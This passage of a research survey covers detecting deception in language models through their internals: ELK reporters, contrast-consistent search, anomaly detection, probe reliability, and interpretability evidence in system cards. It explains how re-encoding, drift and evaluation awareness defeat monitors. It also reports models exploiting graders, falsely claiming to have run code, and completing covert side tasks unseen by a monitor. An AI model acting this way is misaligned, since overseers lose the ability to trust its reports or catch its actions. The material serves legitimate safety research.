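The human simulator's length stays the same, because it reads only the actions and the video, and the predictor has to output the video in readable form anyway. Once each concept takes four numbers, a penalty on length favours the human simulator.

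The figures are invented, and the result depends heavily on how the code is organised. If all 1,000 concepts used the same random bit r as a mask, the translator would need only one extra direction, so it would hardly get longer. It would get much longer if the code differed for every concept.

Narrowing the reporter's task also helps. Christiano and colleagues suggest training a separate reporter for a single question. A translator for one concept starts at 65,536 bits, while a human simulator may still need most of its model of human reasoning. In the example, the code would have to spread that one concept over more than 3,000 numbers before the human simulator became shorter than the translator.

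In "Eliciting Latent Knowledge", the counterexample to the complexity penalty involves no concealment. If the predictor reasons about atoms or fields where people think about solid objects, the translator has to bridge every layer in between, and it may grow longer as predictors become more sophisticated. The report calls the task of matching the two sets of concepts ontology identification. A concept could therefore become hard to read without pressure from any detector, simply because the model has a more detailed picture of the world.

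Language models may be a harder case than the SmartVault. They learn from human writing, so they already contain a detailed model of what people believe and say. A human simulator could use this model instead of including its own, so it could be very short even when every concept lies along a single direction.

Developers could penalise computation time instead of length. A human simulator has to reason from the video to a belief for every question, while a translator can reuse what the predictor has already computed. Short codes such as XOR add little to the translator's time, since it only has to read a second direction and combine two numbers for each answer. This was one of the more promising ideas in the 2021 report, but the translator's advantage could disappear if it has to search an enormous number of variables in the predictor, or if the training scenes are easy for a human to reason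 about.

Another idea is to penalise reporters that use the end of the predictor's computation, because a human simulator needs the finished video. This can fail because what people will believe can be determined before what happens to the diamond. If a robber rigs the camera and then decides whether to steal the diamond, the predictor may compute early on that nobody will notice a theft. A reporter that uses only this early result and answers "the diamond is safe" would avoid the penalty, but it would be wrong whenever the robber steals the diamond.

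### Encryption and the predictor's own decoder

If a model's computation is encrypted, there may be no feasible honest reporter that reads activations alone. In that case, better data and penalties wouldn't help. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* points out that if no efficient algorithm can recognise tampering, gradient descent can't learn an honest reporter, however low its loss would be. The human simulator would still work, since it doesn't need the encrypted variables.

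A reporter may still be able to find the knowledge where the predictor uses it. Christiano and colleagues' signs that a predictor knows a fact include a feature of its computation that reliably tracks the fact and helps lower the predictor's loss. If the predictor decodes the diamond's location at some layer, a reporter can read it there. In the description-length example, choosing one of 32 layers takes just 5 bits, so re-encoding at one layer barely lengthens the translator's description if the network undoes the code at another. The reporter could also copy the part of the network that does the decoding.

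This works best if the decoder produces the concept on its own. A predictor might instead compute the camera's pixels directly from the encoded location. With a convincing fake, those pixels are the same as if the diamond were still there, so a copy of this part of the network would reveal only what the camera shows. The reporter has to use a part of the computation whose result differs between a real diamond and a fake.

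Developers could also look for such a difference in the predictor's ordinary output, for example by having it predict the video of a jeweller testing the stone the next morning. If the predicted test fails, they learn of the swap without reading any activations. But the fake may be good enough to pass, or the AI's plan may include bribing the jeweller. The developers would then again be adding more sensors and hoping that the plan doesn't fool those sensors.

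### What the impossibility theorem proves

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) turns part of the 2021 argument into a theorem. It uses causal influence diagrams, graphs whose arrows show what affects what. These diagrams have separate symbols for facts about the world, an agent's decisions, and the reward it receives. In one example, an AI reads reports of temperature, rainfall and wind, and answers questions about the weather. Sunshine affects these measurements, but the developers have no record of it, so the diagram has no arrow from sunshine to the reward.

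The definition of honesty depends on the agent's own beliefs. Let Y be the variable in the question, and let Pr_A be the probabilities the agent assigns. An answer y is honest if, for every other possible value ŷ,

Pr_A(Y = y | what the agent observes) ≥ Pr_A(Y = ŷ | what the agent observes)

If the agent thinks there is a 60% chance of sun and a 40% chance of cloud, "sunny" is the honest answer, even if the day turns out cloudy. In that case the answer isn't truthful, because a truthful answer has to match the world. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a football referee who relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time. When he repeats one of their mistakes, his call is honest but not truthful.

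In suitable environments, honest and truthful answers provably coincide once an agent is capable enough and its observations determine the answer. Rewarding true answers therefore rewards honesty wherever developers can check the truth. The difficulty is whether the agent also answers honestly where they can't check.

Suppose an engineer labels code as correct or faulty to train an agent. The agent could learn to report whether the code is correct, or to report what the engineer would conclude. Friedl and colleagues call the second kind of agent an evaluation simulator. It is a more general version of the human simulator, because the evaluator doesn't have to be a person.

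If the engineer makes predictable mistakes during training, an honest agent scores lower than an evaluation simulator. For example, if 50 of 1,000 pieces of code contain a kind of bug that the engineer always overlooks, an honest agent that detects every bug matches 950 of the engineer's labels, while an evaluation simulator matches all 1,000. Friedl and colleagues prove that when such mistakes are learnable, every agent that performs optimally in training is dishonest. Random mistakes are less harmful because no strategy can predict them.

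The paper's main theorem covers the case in which the engineer makes no mistakes during training but would make some on other code. In that case, a training strategy may produce the evaluation simulator if it is "indifferent" between agents that perform optimally in training, meaning that, for all the developers know, training could output any of them. This is because the honest agent and the evaluation simulator both get a perfect score in training but give different answers on some code outside the training data, and nothing in the strategy rules out the simulator. So no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent.

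The theorem is weaker than the paper's title suggests, because it gives no probability that training will produce the simulator. Much of the result also depends on the assumption of indifference, which treats every agent that fits the data as equally likely. Real training doesn't find them all with equal probability, and a tendency toward simpler or faster agents might favour either honesty or the simulator.

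The formal model describes an agent only by what it does in each situation and leaves out its activations. Methods that read internals could therefore avoid indifference by treating two agents differently even though they behave identically in training. Friedl and colleagues list feedback from interpretability as future work. Such feedback would have to favour the honest agent to help. A probe fitted to the engineer's labels would not reliably do this, because the labels are consistent with both agents. The feedback needs information that the labels lack, such as which part of the network determines the answer. If the engineer's mistakes are learnable, the feedback must also outweigh the reward for repeating them.

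Some proposals try to detect human simulation by testing whether a reporter's internals help predict people, and penalise the reporter if they do. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes an obfuscated human simulator whose internals would, by design, be of little use for predicting people. The tests can't distinguish it from a direct translator. The reporter can therefore have a concealment problem even if the predictor stores every fact openly.

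Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent and its developers divide the world into the same variables. This leaves out ontology identification, which Christiano and colleagues saw as a central difficulty. A method that avoided the theorem's conclusion would still have to find the human concept among the model's own.

### Finding knowledge without labels

If human labels cause the ambiguity, one response is to stop using them. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which relies on the fact that a statement and its negation have opposite truth values. CCS takes each question twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and records the model's activations for both. It then looks for a linear classifier that minimises

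loss = (p_yes + p_no − 1)² + (min(p_yes, p_no))²

where p_yes and p_no are the probabilities of truth that the classifier gives to the two versions. The first term is zero when the two add up to 1, and the second discourages the classifier from giving 50% to everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 have a loss of 0.01, and 0.5 and 0.5 have a loss of 0.25.

On average across six models and ten question-answering datasets, CCS was 4% more accurate than asking the models directly. It also stayed accurate when prompts led the models to give wrong answers, which is when developers would most need it.

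CCS could easily handle a representation shift, since developers can refit it without labels. Linear CCS would fail on an XOR code for the same reason a linear probe does. A more flexible classifier could decode the XOR, but it would worsen another problem.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that arbitrary features satisfy the same consistency condition. For any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it mentions an animal, a classifier can give 1 to the "yes" version and 0 to the "no" version when the property holds, and do the reverse when it doesn't. Its two probabilities always add up to 1 and its loss is zero, even though its output doesn't depend on which answer is true. This classifier computes an XOR-like combination of the property and the answer. A linear classifier can do this only if the activations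 already have a direction for that combination, while a sufficiently flexible one can do it for any property it can extract from them.

This happened in their experiments, where unsupervised methods picked out whichever feature was most prominent. *Challenges With Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, a talk on the work, describes a task in which a model had to decide whether a text was about a company or something else, such as an animal. The researchers added a character called Alice, an anti-capitalist who always answers wrongly about companies and correctly about everything else. About half the classifiers trained with methods like CCS learned Alice's answers instead of the truth. Farquhar and colleagues expect later unsupervised methods to have the same difficulty separating what a model knows from what a simulated character would say.

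Long conversations can cause similar failures. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) found that CCS usually did better than chance with no earlier conversation in the model's context, but usually worse than chance on questions related to a long conversation. After a long conversation, it wasn't consistently reliable even on general factual questions. Nobody had trained these models to evade CCS. The worse-than-chance results suggest that the information was still readable but the classifier interpreted it backwards.

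Other methods search for consistency in a model's labels instead of its activations. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) tested one such method on predicting an author's gender from blog posts, a task at which the pretrained models are far better than people. Prompting with weak human labels did not elicit the models' full ability, which supports the idea that human labels can limit what a model reports.

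The same paper also shows that an unsupervised method can find a concept only if the concept is already prominent in the model. The researchers invented a preference for poems that mention the sun and used the method to judge which of two poems was better. It did no better than guessing, because nothing had led the model to connect a poem's quality with the sun. This is a problem for detecting deception, because a concept can matter a great deal to developers without being prominent in the model.

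More recent research combines the two approaches. *3 challenges and 2 hopes for the safety of unsupervised elicitation*, which describes work published by Anthropic, lists features more prominent than truth as one of the challenges. Its experiments also cover unbalanced data and impossible tasks. One hope is to use unsupervised methods to find several candidate classifiers on hard questions, then use easy, labelled questions to choose the truthful one. This could rule out Alice's answers if some of the easy questions are about companies, but not a human simulator, which answers every easy question correctly.

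### Looking for unusual mechanisms

Mechanistic anomaly detection does not require finding where the predictor represents the truth. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes collecting scenes in which the diamond appears safe because it is safe, then finding an explanation of how the predictor's computation makes it appear safe. When a new plan also produces a video in which the diamond appears safe, the detector checks whether the same explanation applies.

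Normally, the image stays the same from frame to frame because light keeps reflecting off the same stable arrangement of atoms. If a robber swaps in a fake between two frames, the image stays the same because the robber copied the diamond's appearance. The detector only needs to detect that the usual explanation has failed, so it doesn't need examples of theft or a translation of the predictor's concepts into human ones. The proposal's author hopes the same method would catch a model that answered honestly during training in order to survive, then began deceiving people after deployment.

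Researchers have no generally accepted definition of an anomalous mechanism, so they use statistical substitutes in experiments. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025), Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to answer correctly when the prompt contained a name like Alice and to use a faulty rule when it contained a name like Bob. They adapted the tasks, which include arithmetic and city populations, from *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023). They trained detectors on easy Alice-type questions, then tested whether the detectors could identify Bob-type questions among harder ones with new names.

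One standard detector uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an activation x is from the average trusted activation μ, relative to how much trusted activations vary in that direction:

d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the trusted activations vary. If they have a standard deviation of 10 along one axis and 1 along an uncorrelated axis, a point 5 units from the average is ordinary along the first axis but extreme along the second.

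Detectors that also had access to unlabelled test questions performed best. One averaged an AUROC of 0.936 on Mistral but only 0.791 on Llama. No detector worked across all models and tasks. On Llama, average scores for tasks other than arithmetic were all below 0.8, and many were close to chance. Detection was usually easier with only one name of each type, which suggests that some of the earlier success came from recognising Alice's name.

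Even with more names, the detectors may have responded to the kind of prompt instead of the faulty reasoning. On questions where Alice and Bob would give the same answer, the two AUROCs were still 0.926 and 0.806. The detectors may have detected a different process that happened to reach the same answer, as a mechanistic detector should, or only that the name was more like Bob than Alice.

The Mahalanobis distance behaves differently from a linear probe in each case. After a representation shift, a frozen anomaly detector would tend to flag too many activations, because even honest ones would be far from the old mean. If developers recompute the mean μ and covariance Σ on trusted examples, every distance returns to its earlier value, since a change of coordinates transforms the activation x, μ and Σ together.

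The detector can also catch lies in the two-number XOR code, which a logistic probe can't learn to separate from honest pairs even with labels. Suppose the trusted examples are all honest, so they contain only the pairs (0, 0) and (1, 1), with random noise of standard deviation 0.1 in each number. Honest pairs then vary a lot along the diagonal but very little across it, and both lies, (0, 1) and (1, 0), are off the diagonal. If we ignore noise in the pair being tested, an honest pair has a distance of about 1 and a lie has a distance of about 7.

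This advantage disappears with a parity of three numbers. Any two of the numbers are unrelated in the honest examples, so the covariance matrix doesn't reflect the code, and lies are exactly as far from the average as honest replies. Johnston and colleagues also found that their detectors tended to work best where the two kinds of activations were linearly separable. Their experiments therefore don't show that these methods can catch re-encoded knowledge in a language model.

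Even a perfect detector of new mechanisms would raise false alarms, because it would also flag cases where the AI keeps the diamond safe with a technique that never appeared in the trusted scenes. One proposal for distinguishing such a defence from tampering is to remove some of the AI's actions and predict the result. Half-finished tampering might leave one camera showing the diamond and another showing an empty pedestal, while a half-finished defence would normally leave all the cameras showing a theft. But if a robber is also attacking the cameras, removing some of the AI's defences could also make the cameras disagree.

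Encrypted computation might defeat anomaly detection altogether, and the Alignment Research Center considers whether something similar could happen without encryption. The Fermat test checks whether a number n is prime by picking a random smaller number a and testing whether aⁿ leaves a remainder of a when divided by n. Every prime passes, but so does 561 (3 × 11 × 17), because 560 happens to be divisible by 2, 10 and 16. A network that had learned only this test would accept 7 and 561 for different reasons, but no part of it would represent the difference. It would be odd to say such a network hides knowledge, since in a sense it doesn't know which numbers are prime.

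Better primality tests exist, so this is only an analogy for a case in which no efficient method could tell the two reasons apart. The post reports no known clear example of such a case, but puts the chance that all sufficiently distinct mechanisms can be told apart well enough to rule out sensor tampering at only about 20%. The fallback is to protect the sensors so that fooling them takes more effort than guarding the diamond.

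## What can be claimed when a model's intentions are checked from its internals

A developer who looks for deception in a model's activations and finds none could make claims ranging from "this detector found no deception" to "the model does not intend to deceive anyone." Developers can be tempted to move from the first claim to the second without new evidence.

### Four claims of increasing strength

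Suppose a developer asks a model whether it deliberately did badly on a safety test. The model answers no, and a deception probe does not flag the answer. The table lists four claims the developer might make.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Silence: this probe did not flag this answer | The score, the threshold, and the probe's record on known lies | All three cases leave the claim true but uninformative |
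| Unreadability: no reader of a stated class can find signs of deception | Readers refitted to this model at every layer and position | Re-encoding outside that class, or encrypted computation, makes it a poor guide to what the model represents |
| No causal role: a concept of deceiving the developer does not affect the answer | Interventions that remove or replace the concept without changing the behaviour | A re-encoded second copy, or encrypted computation that the intervention leaves in place |
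| No intention: the model is not trying to deceive the developer | The same causal evidence in every situation that matters, and an account of what an intention is | Any of the three cases, or an intention that the network doesn't store as a concept |

Refitting a probe accounts for a shift in how the model represents a concept, so saying that the concept is unreadable after refitting is a much stronger claim than saying that the original probe no longer detects it. But the claim covers only the methods the developer tried, and small test sets limit it further. If a refitted probe has an AUROC of 0.5 on 50 lies and 50 honest replies, the 95% margin of error is about 0.11, so the true value could be 0.6. With 1,000 of each, the margin shrinks to about 0.025. A careful developer would therefore claim that no linear probe they tested did better than a stated figure, not that no linear probe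 can find the concept.

A concept can be readable from a model's internals without having a causal role in the behaviour at issue. A model that helps people recognise scams has to represent deception, and a probe may find that representation even if the model never misleads its own users. So a developer who wants to know about a model's intentions will usually learn more from interventions than from another probe.

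Those interventions are hard to design for an intention, because copying activations between runs requires two runs that differ only in the concept being tested. Researchers can get such runs for a secret word by training two models with different words. To test for an intention to deceive, they would need a second run in which the model gives the same answer for an honest reason, and they would have to know that the reason was honest.

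### How much silence is worth

The value of a silent detector depends on how likely deception was beforehand and how often the detector misses it. If p is the prior probability that the model is deceptive, r the recall and f the false alarm rate, then

P(deceptive | silence) = p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

If 100 of 1,000 models are deceptive, p is 10%. A probe with 95% recall and a 1% false alarm rate leaves 5 of the deceptive models and 891 of the honest ones unflagged. Since 5 of these 896 models are deceptive, the probability that a model is deceptive falls from 10% to about 0.6% when the probe doesn't flag it.

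If the probe's recall on this kind of model is really 20%, it does not flag 80 of the deceptive models and the same 891 honest ones. About 8% of the unflagged models (80 out of 971) are then deceptive. The developer has learned almost nothing, although the probe's output is the same in both cases.

Even modest doubt about the probe's recall matters. If the developer thinks there is a 90% chance that recall is 95% and a 10% chance that it is 20%, the average miss rate is 12.5%, and the probability of deception when the probe flags nothing is 1.4%. Nearly two thirds of this risk comes from the possibility that the probe works badly on this model. A good test of whether the existing probe still works would reduce the risk more than a more accurate probe would.

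The same doubt weakens a flag less. If the false alarm rate stays at 1%, the probability that a flagged model is deceptive is 91% with 95% recall and still 69% with 20% recall.

Repeating the test helps only if the misses are independent. Suppose recall is 20% per reply and the probe flags none of ten replies. If the misses are independent, the probability of deception falls to 1.3%. But if the probe misses the first lie because the model's activations have moved past the probe's decision boundary, it will miss the other nine for the same reason, and the probability will stay at 8% to 9%.

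The calculation also assumes that a deceptive model lies while the developer is watching. If deceptive models lie in only half of the audits, a probe with 95% recall on lies will miss about 52% of them, and a result with no lies flagged will lower the probability that a model is deceptive only to 5.5%.

### Why measured recall may not apply to the model under audit

Developers measure recall on lies they already know about, and the lies they most want to catch may be different. For example, Hollinsworth and colleagues' probe missed most uninstructed lies. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that the problem is more basic, because researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception. They define this as systematically trying to cause a false belief to achieve some outcome.

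Much apparent deception requires no idea of what others believe. An opossum that plays dead misleads predators by instinct. A dog may whine at the door just because whining has led to time in the garden. One way to test whether the dog is responding to its owner's beliefs is to see whether it gives up when the owner is clearly sceptical. A poker player, by contrast, bluffs because of what the bluff will make an opponent think, and would play differently against a different opponent.

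Smith and colleagues apply this distinction to a model that summarised loan applications. Training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured groups more critically, which fooled the monitor. It may have planned this, or it may only have learned a habit of harsher wording. Researchers would need to know which before they could say whether a detector of strategic deception should have flagged it.

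A second difficulty is that a model may treat a role-play prompt as fiction, in which case it may not be trying to mislead anyone. In one prompt from MASK, the honesty benchmark, the model plays a secret service agent who must tell the president whether a secure facility has been breached. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the false assurance the role called for, but it also described its own ramrod posture and steady voice, as if writing a story. When the researchers asked it to guess the job of whoever wrote such prompts, it often answered AI safety researcher or engineer, which it rarely did for prompts from real applications.

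A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and found it very hard to get Gemini to stop claiming this. They think the prompt changed Gemini's belief about its identity. If they are right, a researcher who labelled these answers as lies because Gemini identifies itself correctly elsewhere would be training a detector on sincere mistakes.

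Mislabelled examples can distort recall in both directions. If a test set has 100 examples labelled as lies, but 80 are role-play and only 20 are strategic lies, a probe that detects just the role-play will score 80% recall while missing all the strategic lies the developer is worried about. The developer would probably discard a probe that detects all 20 strategic lies and none of the role-play, because its measured recall would be only 20%.

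Labelling deception from a model's written reasoning avoids some of this ambiguity, because a model that writes out a plan to deceive is easy to label. But this method labels deception as honest if it never appears in the reasoning. A detector that has learned to recognise written plans would pass a test that uses these labels, but could still fail on a model that doesn't write its plans down.

### Whether an intention is one stored variable

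Even with perfect labels, a detector needs something in the network to detect. Detection would be easiest if a single feature were active whenever the model deceives. Smith and colleagues don't assume this, and by default they expect the simpler forms of deception to use different mechanisms in different situations.

One approach, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, defines beliefs and goals through prediction. On this view, a system has a belief to the extent that treating it as having that belief lets us predict what it does. An explicit internal representation might be sufficient for a belief, but it isn't necessary. Philosophers who hold a representational view disagree, because they think a belief requires an internal structure that expresses its content.

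A chess program illustrates the difference. In a discovered attack, a player moves one piece out of the way so that another can attack. A program that searches through possible moves may play discovered attacks often enough for an opponent to plan around them. The program doesn't need a variable that represents discovered attacks, because each one can come from a separate search.

A language model could in principle deceive reviewers without representing an intention to deceive. Suppose it considers several replies, predicts how a reviewer would rate each, and writes the one with the highest predicted rating. When the reviewer can't check the facts, that reply will sometimes be false. Over many conversations, the model would mislead reviewers mainly where they can't check, as a strategic liar would. Refitted probes, more powerful methods of reading the model's internals, and a search of every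 layer could all fail to find an intention to deceive, even though the model hadn't re-encoded or encrypted anything.

Developers might still find the parts that produce the deception. In this example, the model has to represent the predicted ratings, and it may also represent which reply is true. A detector that reads both could flag cases where the model gave a false reply instead of a true one because of the predicted ratings. Smith and colleagues think this exact kind of search is not very plausible in language models, but note that models that reason in activations instead of words might do something similar.

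Another approach is to look for statements the model believes to be false, whatever its reason for making them. This target is easier to define, and it would cover strategic lies along with role-play and forced answers. But this approach would miss a model that misleads people by leaving out an important fact, since every statement it makes could be true.

A model's beliefs and intentions are also hard to infer from its behaviour. People can often infer an animal's beliefs from its actions because they have a good idea of what it wants, such as food or safety. With a language model, they are unsure of both its beliefs and its goals. When a chatbot contradicts itself across conversations, it is also unclear which statement it believes. Smith and colleagues suggest that agents may be easier to study, because researchers can observe an agent acting in ways that contradict what it says.

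Even if every test of a model's internals comes back negative, the claim that it has no deceptive intention needs evidence about its behaviour across many situations. Such evidence can show that no deceptive goal is needed to predict what the model does. Probe results can also support that conclusion.

### What developers have reported

Developers publish internal evidence mainly in system cards, which describe the tests a developer ran on a new model, and risk reports, which present an argument about how dangerous the developer's models are. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has used such evidence in both.

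Much of this work concerns evaluation awareness, which is when a model recognises that it is being tested. If a model behaves well only because it recognises a test, good test results are weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. In 2025, Anthropic studied this in a Claude Sonnet model by steering, which means adding a vector to the model's activations, or subtracting one, while it runs. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) cites this study as a case where a simple method worked better than more complex ones.

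*White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), reports that Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on one layer about two thirds of the way through the network. Its features included "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". Anthropic used gradients to estimate which features affected the output. A feature that fires is evidence that the model represents something like the feature's label. If no such feature fired, that would support only the claim that a sparse autoencoder found nothing of this kind at that layer.

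The researchers also looked for evaluation awareness that the model did not put into words. Yalvaçer explains in *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* that they then suppressed the internal representations they had found and checked whether the behaviour changed. Showing that a representation plays a causal role requires this kind of experiment.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) makes a much stronger claim. A heading in its sabotage argument reads "No dangerous coherent misaligned goals, limited context-dependent misalignment". The first half is a claim about intentions, though "dangerous" and "coherent" narrow it. Anthropic made the same claim in its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, drawing on simulated scenarios, monitoring and external testing as well as interpretability. The internal evidence alone could not have supported the claim. In April, Anthropic judged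 the overall risk from Mythos Preview to be "very low, but higher than for previous models".

Internal tools have often been more useful for finding problems than for ruling them out. Digital Applied (2026), reporting on the June system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, describes an analysis of coding environments that gave the model strong incentives to exploit the grader. In about 24% of training episodes, interpretability tools found signs that the model thought it was being graded, though it almost never said so. The card classed 6% as actively exploitative. The awareness affected how the model presented its work, such as how much it hedged, but not the code itself. This is more informative than a count of how often a feature fired, because it identifies the output that the awareness seems to affect.

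Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next model, covering Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, describes the method in more detail. Anthropic used a natural language autoencoder, which explains the activation at one token in words and is similar in purpose to an activation oracle. Another Claude model used this tool to look for places where the internal state of the model under study differed from what it wrote. Claude then grouped the findings, and people reviewed the groups.

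In one case, a user asked for a better computer opponent for a browser game. The model had no way to run code, but it reported that its second strategy won decisively "in my runs". The tool's explanations of the activations at those words included "inventing a narrative of having run the experiment". In another case, the model spent many simulated months supporting an emotionally dependent user and behaved well throughout. The tool repeatedly described the conversation as a graded exercise, although the text never mentioned grading.

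The two readouts deserve different degrees of trust. Anyone who read the coding conversation and knew that the model had no code tools could work out that the runs never happened, so the tool may have inferred this from text it recovered from the activations. The readout about grading goes beyond the conversation, and much later the model briefly considered in its written reasoning whether the scenario was a role-play or a test. But the tool, like the model, may mistake long, artificial conversations like this for tests. Running the tool on similar conversations from real users as a control would help distinguish these explanations.

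Other findings were that the model left out an important caveat and that it seemed to have chosen an action before it began to reason about it. Anthropic concluded that none of the findings were "indicators of significant misalignment concerns". This is a judgement about intentions, but it rests on a narrow sample. Anthropic ran the tool on transcripts that its behavioural monitoring had already flagged, and every activation came from an early snapshot of the model. If the finished model had deceived people without being flagged, this analysis would not have examined the transcript.

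Anthropic acknowledged that a sufficiently clever model could fool its assessment. It also raised its estimate of the risk that misalignment would cause catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low", because of behavioural evidence from incidents in cybersecurity evaluations rather than the internal analysis. To judge whether the model deliberately underperformed on tests of dangerous abilities, Anthropic relied on a review of 800 transcripts and did not report a check of the model's internals.

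In November 2026, Claude Mythos 5.2 and Claude Fable 5.2 said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected they were being evaluated. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic said this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. Anthropic still rated the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations as low, citing interpretability research alongside monitoring, transcript reviews and external tests.

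Anthropic presents each new alignment argument as a set of changes to the previous one. For Mythos 5.2, it treated some claims as weaker because the model is more capable of covert action, and left the others unchanged. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, broadly accepts the conclusion but worries that this format could lead Anthropic to rely on an argument for too long, since each change looks small. This risk is especially high for internal evidence, because frozen probes can lose much of their recall after an ordinary model update.

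OpenAI has also used classifiers that read activations, but their purpose in GPT-5.6's safeguards was to detect users who were trying to misuse the model for cyberattacks. A classifier can do this well without revealing anything about the model's own aims. In a September 2026 update to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI cautioned that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". The warning was about its alignment evaluations, but it applies equally to a probe that has flagged nothing.

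### Whether interpretability can certify honesty

In a 2025 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that better interpretability could make AI systems much safer. Developers who could look inside a model might be able to block all the tricks that get it to misbehave, instead of discovering them one at a time. Many researchers had drawn a stronger conclusion, that interpretability looked like the way to make sure a model is honest. A deceptive model can write whatever its developers want to read, but faking its internal computation seems much harder.

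Nanda had once accepted this argument, but rejected it in a reply to the essay. He thinks it holds behavioural tests to a demanding standard but doesn't apply that standard to interpretability. Current tools leave errors in their descriptions of a network, and networks pack many features into the same activations. The hardest problem is proving that a model has no mechanism for deception, because a researcher who finds none can't easily tell whether the model lacks one or the search missed it. Nobody knows whether understanding 99% of a model would be enough. Nanda concluded that neither approach is likely to provide highly reliable safeguards against an AI far more intelligent than people, though he was less sure what large numbers of AI researchers might achieve.

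One reader of Nanda's argument suggested a way to avoid having to prove that a model contains no deception. If researchers understood 99.9% of the model, they could build a new one from the part they understood and discard the rest, along with any deception it contained. Nanda replied that current descriptions of models can carry hidden information in the exact values of their features. He also doubted that combining many simple parts that each make sense alone would always produce something safe. His larger objection was that researchers are nowhere near understanding 99.9% of a model.

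Other readers thought he was asking for too much. If models help train their successors, developers may only need to know whether deception is becoming more or less common with each generation. A detector with mediocre recall could show this trend, but only if its recall stayed the same across generations, and drift makes that doubtful.

Nanda's position leaves a substantial role for internal evidence. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he called himself "a big convert to probes" because they are simple and they work, and he argued for a portfolio of methods. A probe adds value if it detects deceptive models that other tests miss. Suppose the prior probability of deception is again 10%, behavioural tests miss 30% of deceptive models, and a probe misses 50%, each with a false alarm rate of 1%. If a model passes the behavioural tests, the probability that it is deceptive is 3.3%. If the probe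 does not flag it either, and the two methods fail independently, the probability falls to 1.7%. If the probe misses every deceptive model that the behavioural tests miss, the probability stays at 3.3%.

Evidence from a model's internals is probably somewhat independent of what the model writes, because companies train their products heavily to sound friendly and honest, and this puts more pressure on the writing than on the activations. Written reasoning is also becoming a less complete record. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI acknowledged the model is harder to monitor through its reasoning.

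In one test, Anthropic instructed Mythos 5.1 to complete a harmful side task without alerting a monitor. The model succeeded in 16% to 17% of attempts when the monitor could read its reasoning. Its success rate hardly changed when Anthropic turned extended reasoning off, so the model didn't need to write out a plan, and a monitor can't rely on finding the relevant reasoning in the text. Because the model was following instructions, the result doesn't show that it has deceptive aims of its own.

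Interpretability can also be useful for generating hypotheses well before it is reliable enough to certify anything. If a tool suggests that a model thinks it is being graded, developers can design a more realistic test, or suppress the model's representation of being graded and repeat the original test. Errors matter less in this use because a false readout wastes some time, whereas a false assurance of honesty could lead developers to release a dangerous model.

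It may be harder to use internal evidence to persuade other people. A company that asks a regulator to stop a release because of a probe score has to show that the probe works on that kind of deception, and Smith and colleagues argue that researchers can't yet do this. A false report that contradicts an agent's logs is much easier for an outsider to check.

### What a careful report should disclose

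Readers of a system card can't rerun most of its tests. They depend on what the developer discloses, which is why outside groups have begun to assess the documents themselves. In one such review, Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a Norwegian research centre compared the transparency and verifiability of cards from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. For evidence from a model's internals, a careful report would answer these questions:

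- Which claim is the developer making? "The probe did not fire" and "the model is honest" should not appear as if they were the same finding.
- Did the detector take part in training, whether through a gradient, a reward or the selection of data? If so, which detectors did the developer keep out of training, and do they still work?
- Did the developer refit the detector to the finished model, or at least recompute its threshold? Activations can drift even when nobody penalises the detector's score, so a result from an early snapshot may not apply to the model on release.
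- Which layers, token positions and kinds of reader did the developer try, including the ones that found nothing?
- How did the developer choose the transcripts? Results from flagged conversations say little about those that raised no flag.
- What happened in the controls? For a tool that describes activations in words, these should include a run with the text alone and a run without activations.
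- Which known positives did the detector catch, how many did it miss, and at what false alarm rate? The report should say whether the lies came from the model under audit and how the developer knew they were lies.

The number of known lies a detector is tested on matters as much as its measured recall, the share of those lies it catches. A detector that catches 5 lies out of 5 could still have a true recall as low as 55%, at 95% confidence. If it catches 50 out of 50, the lower limit is 94%. Both limits apply only to lies of the kind in the sample.

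Anthropic's section on the internals of Mythos 5.1 identifies the tool and the snapshot and describes how Anthropic selected transcripts, but it doesn't give the tool's error rate or report a text-only control. Without those, readers can treat the readouts as leads but can't calculate how much a clean result should reassure them.

A report that met this standard might state that a linear probe at layer 20 caught all 50 lies that the developer had confirmed from agent logs. It might add that the probe had been refitted to the release version and never used to train the model, that it falsely flagged 1% of honest replies, and that it missed the model's denial of having underperformed on a safety test. Readers could put those figures into the formula above, with their own prior and discount for lies unlike those 50.
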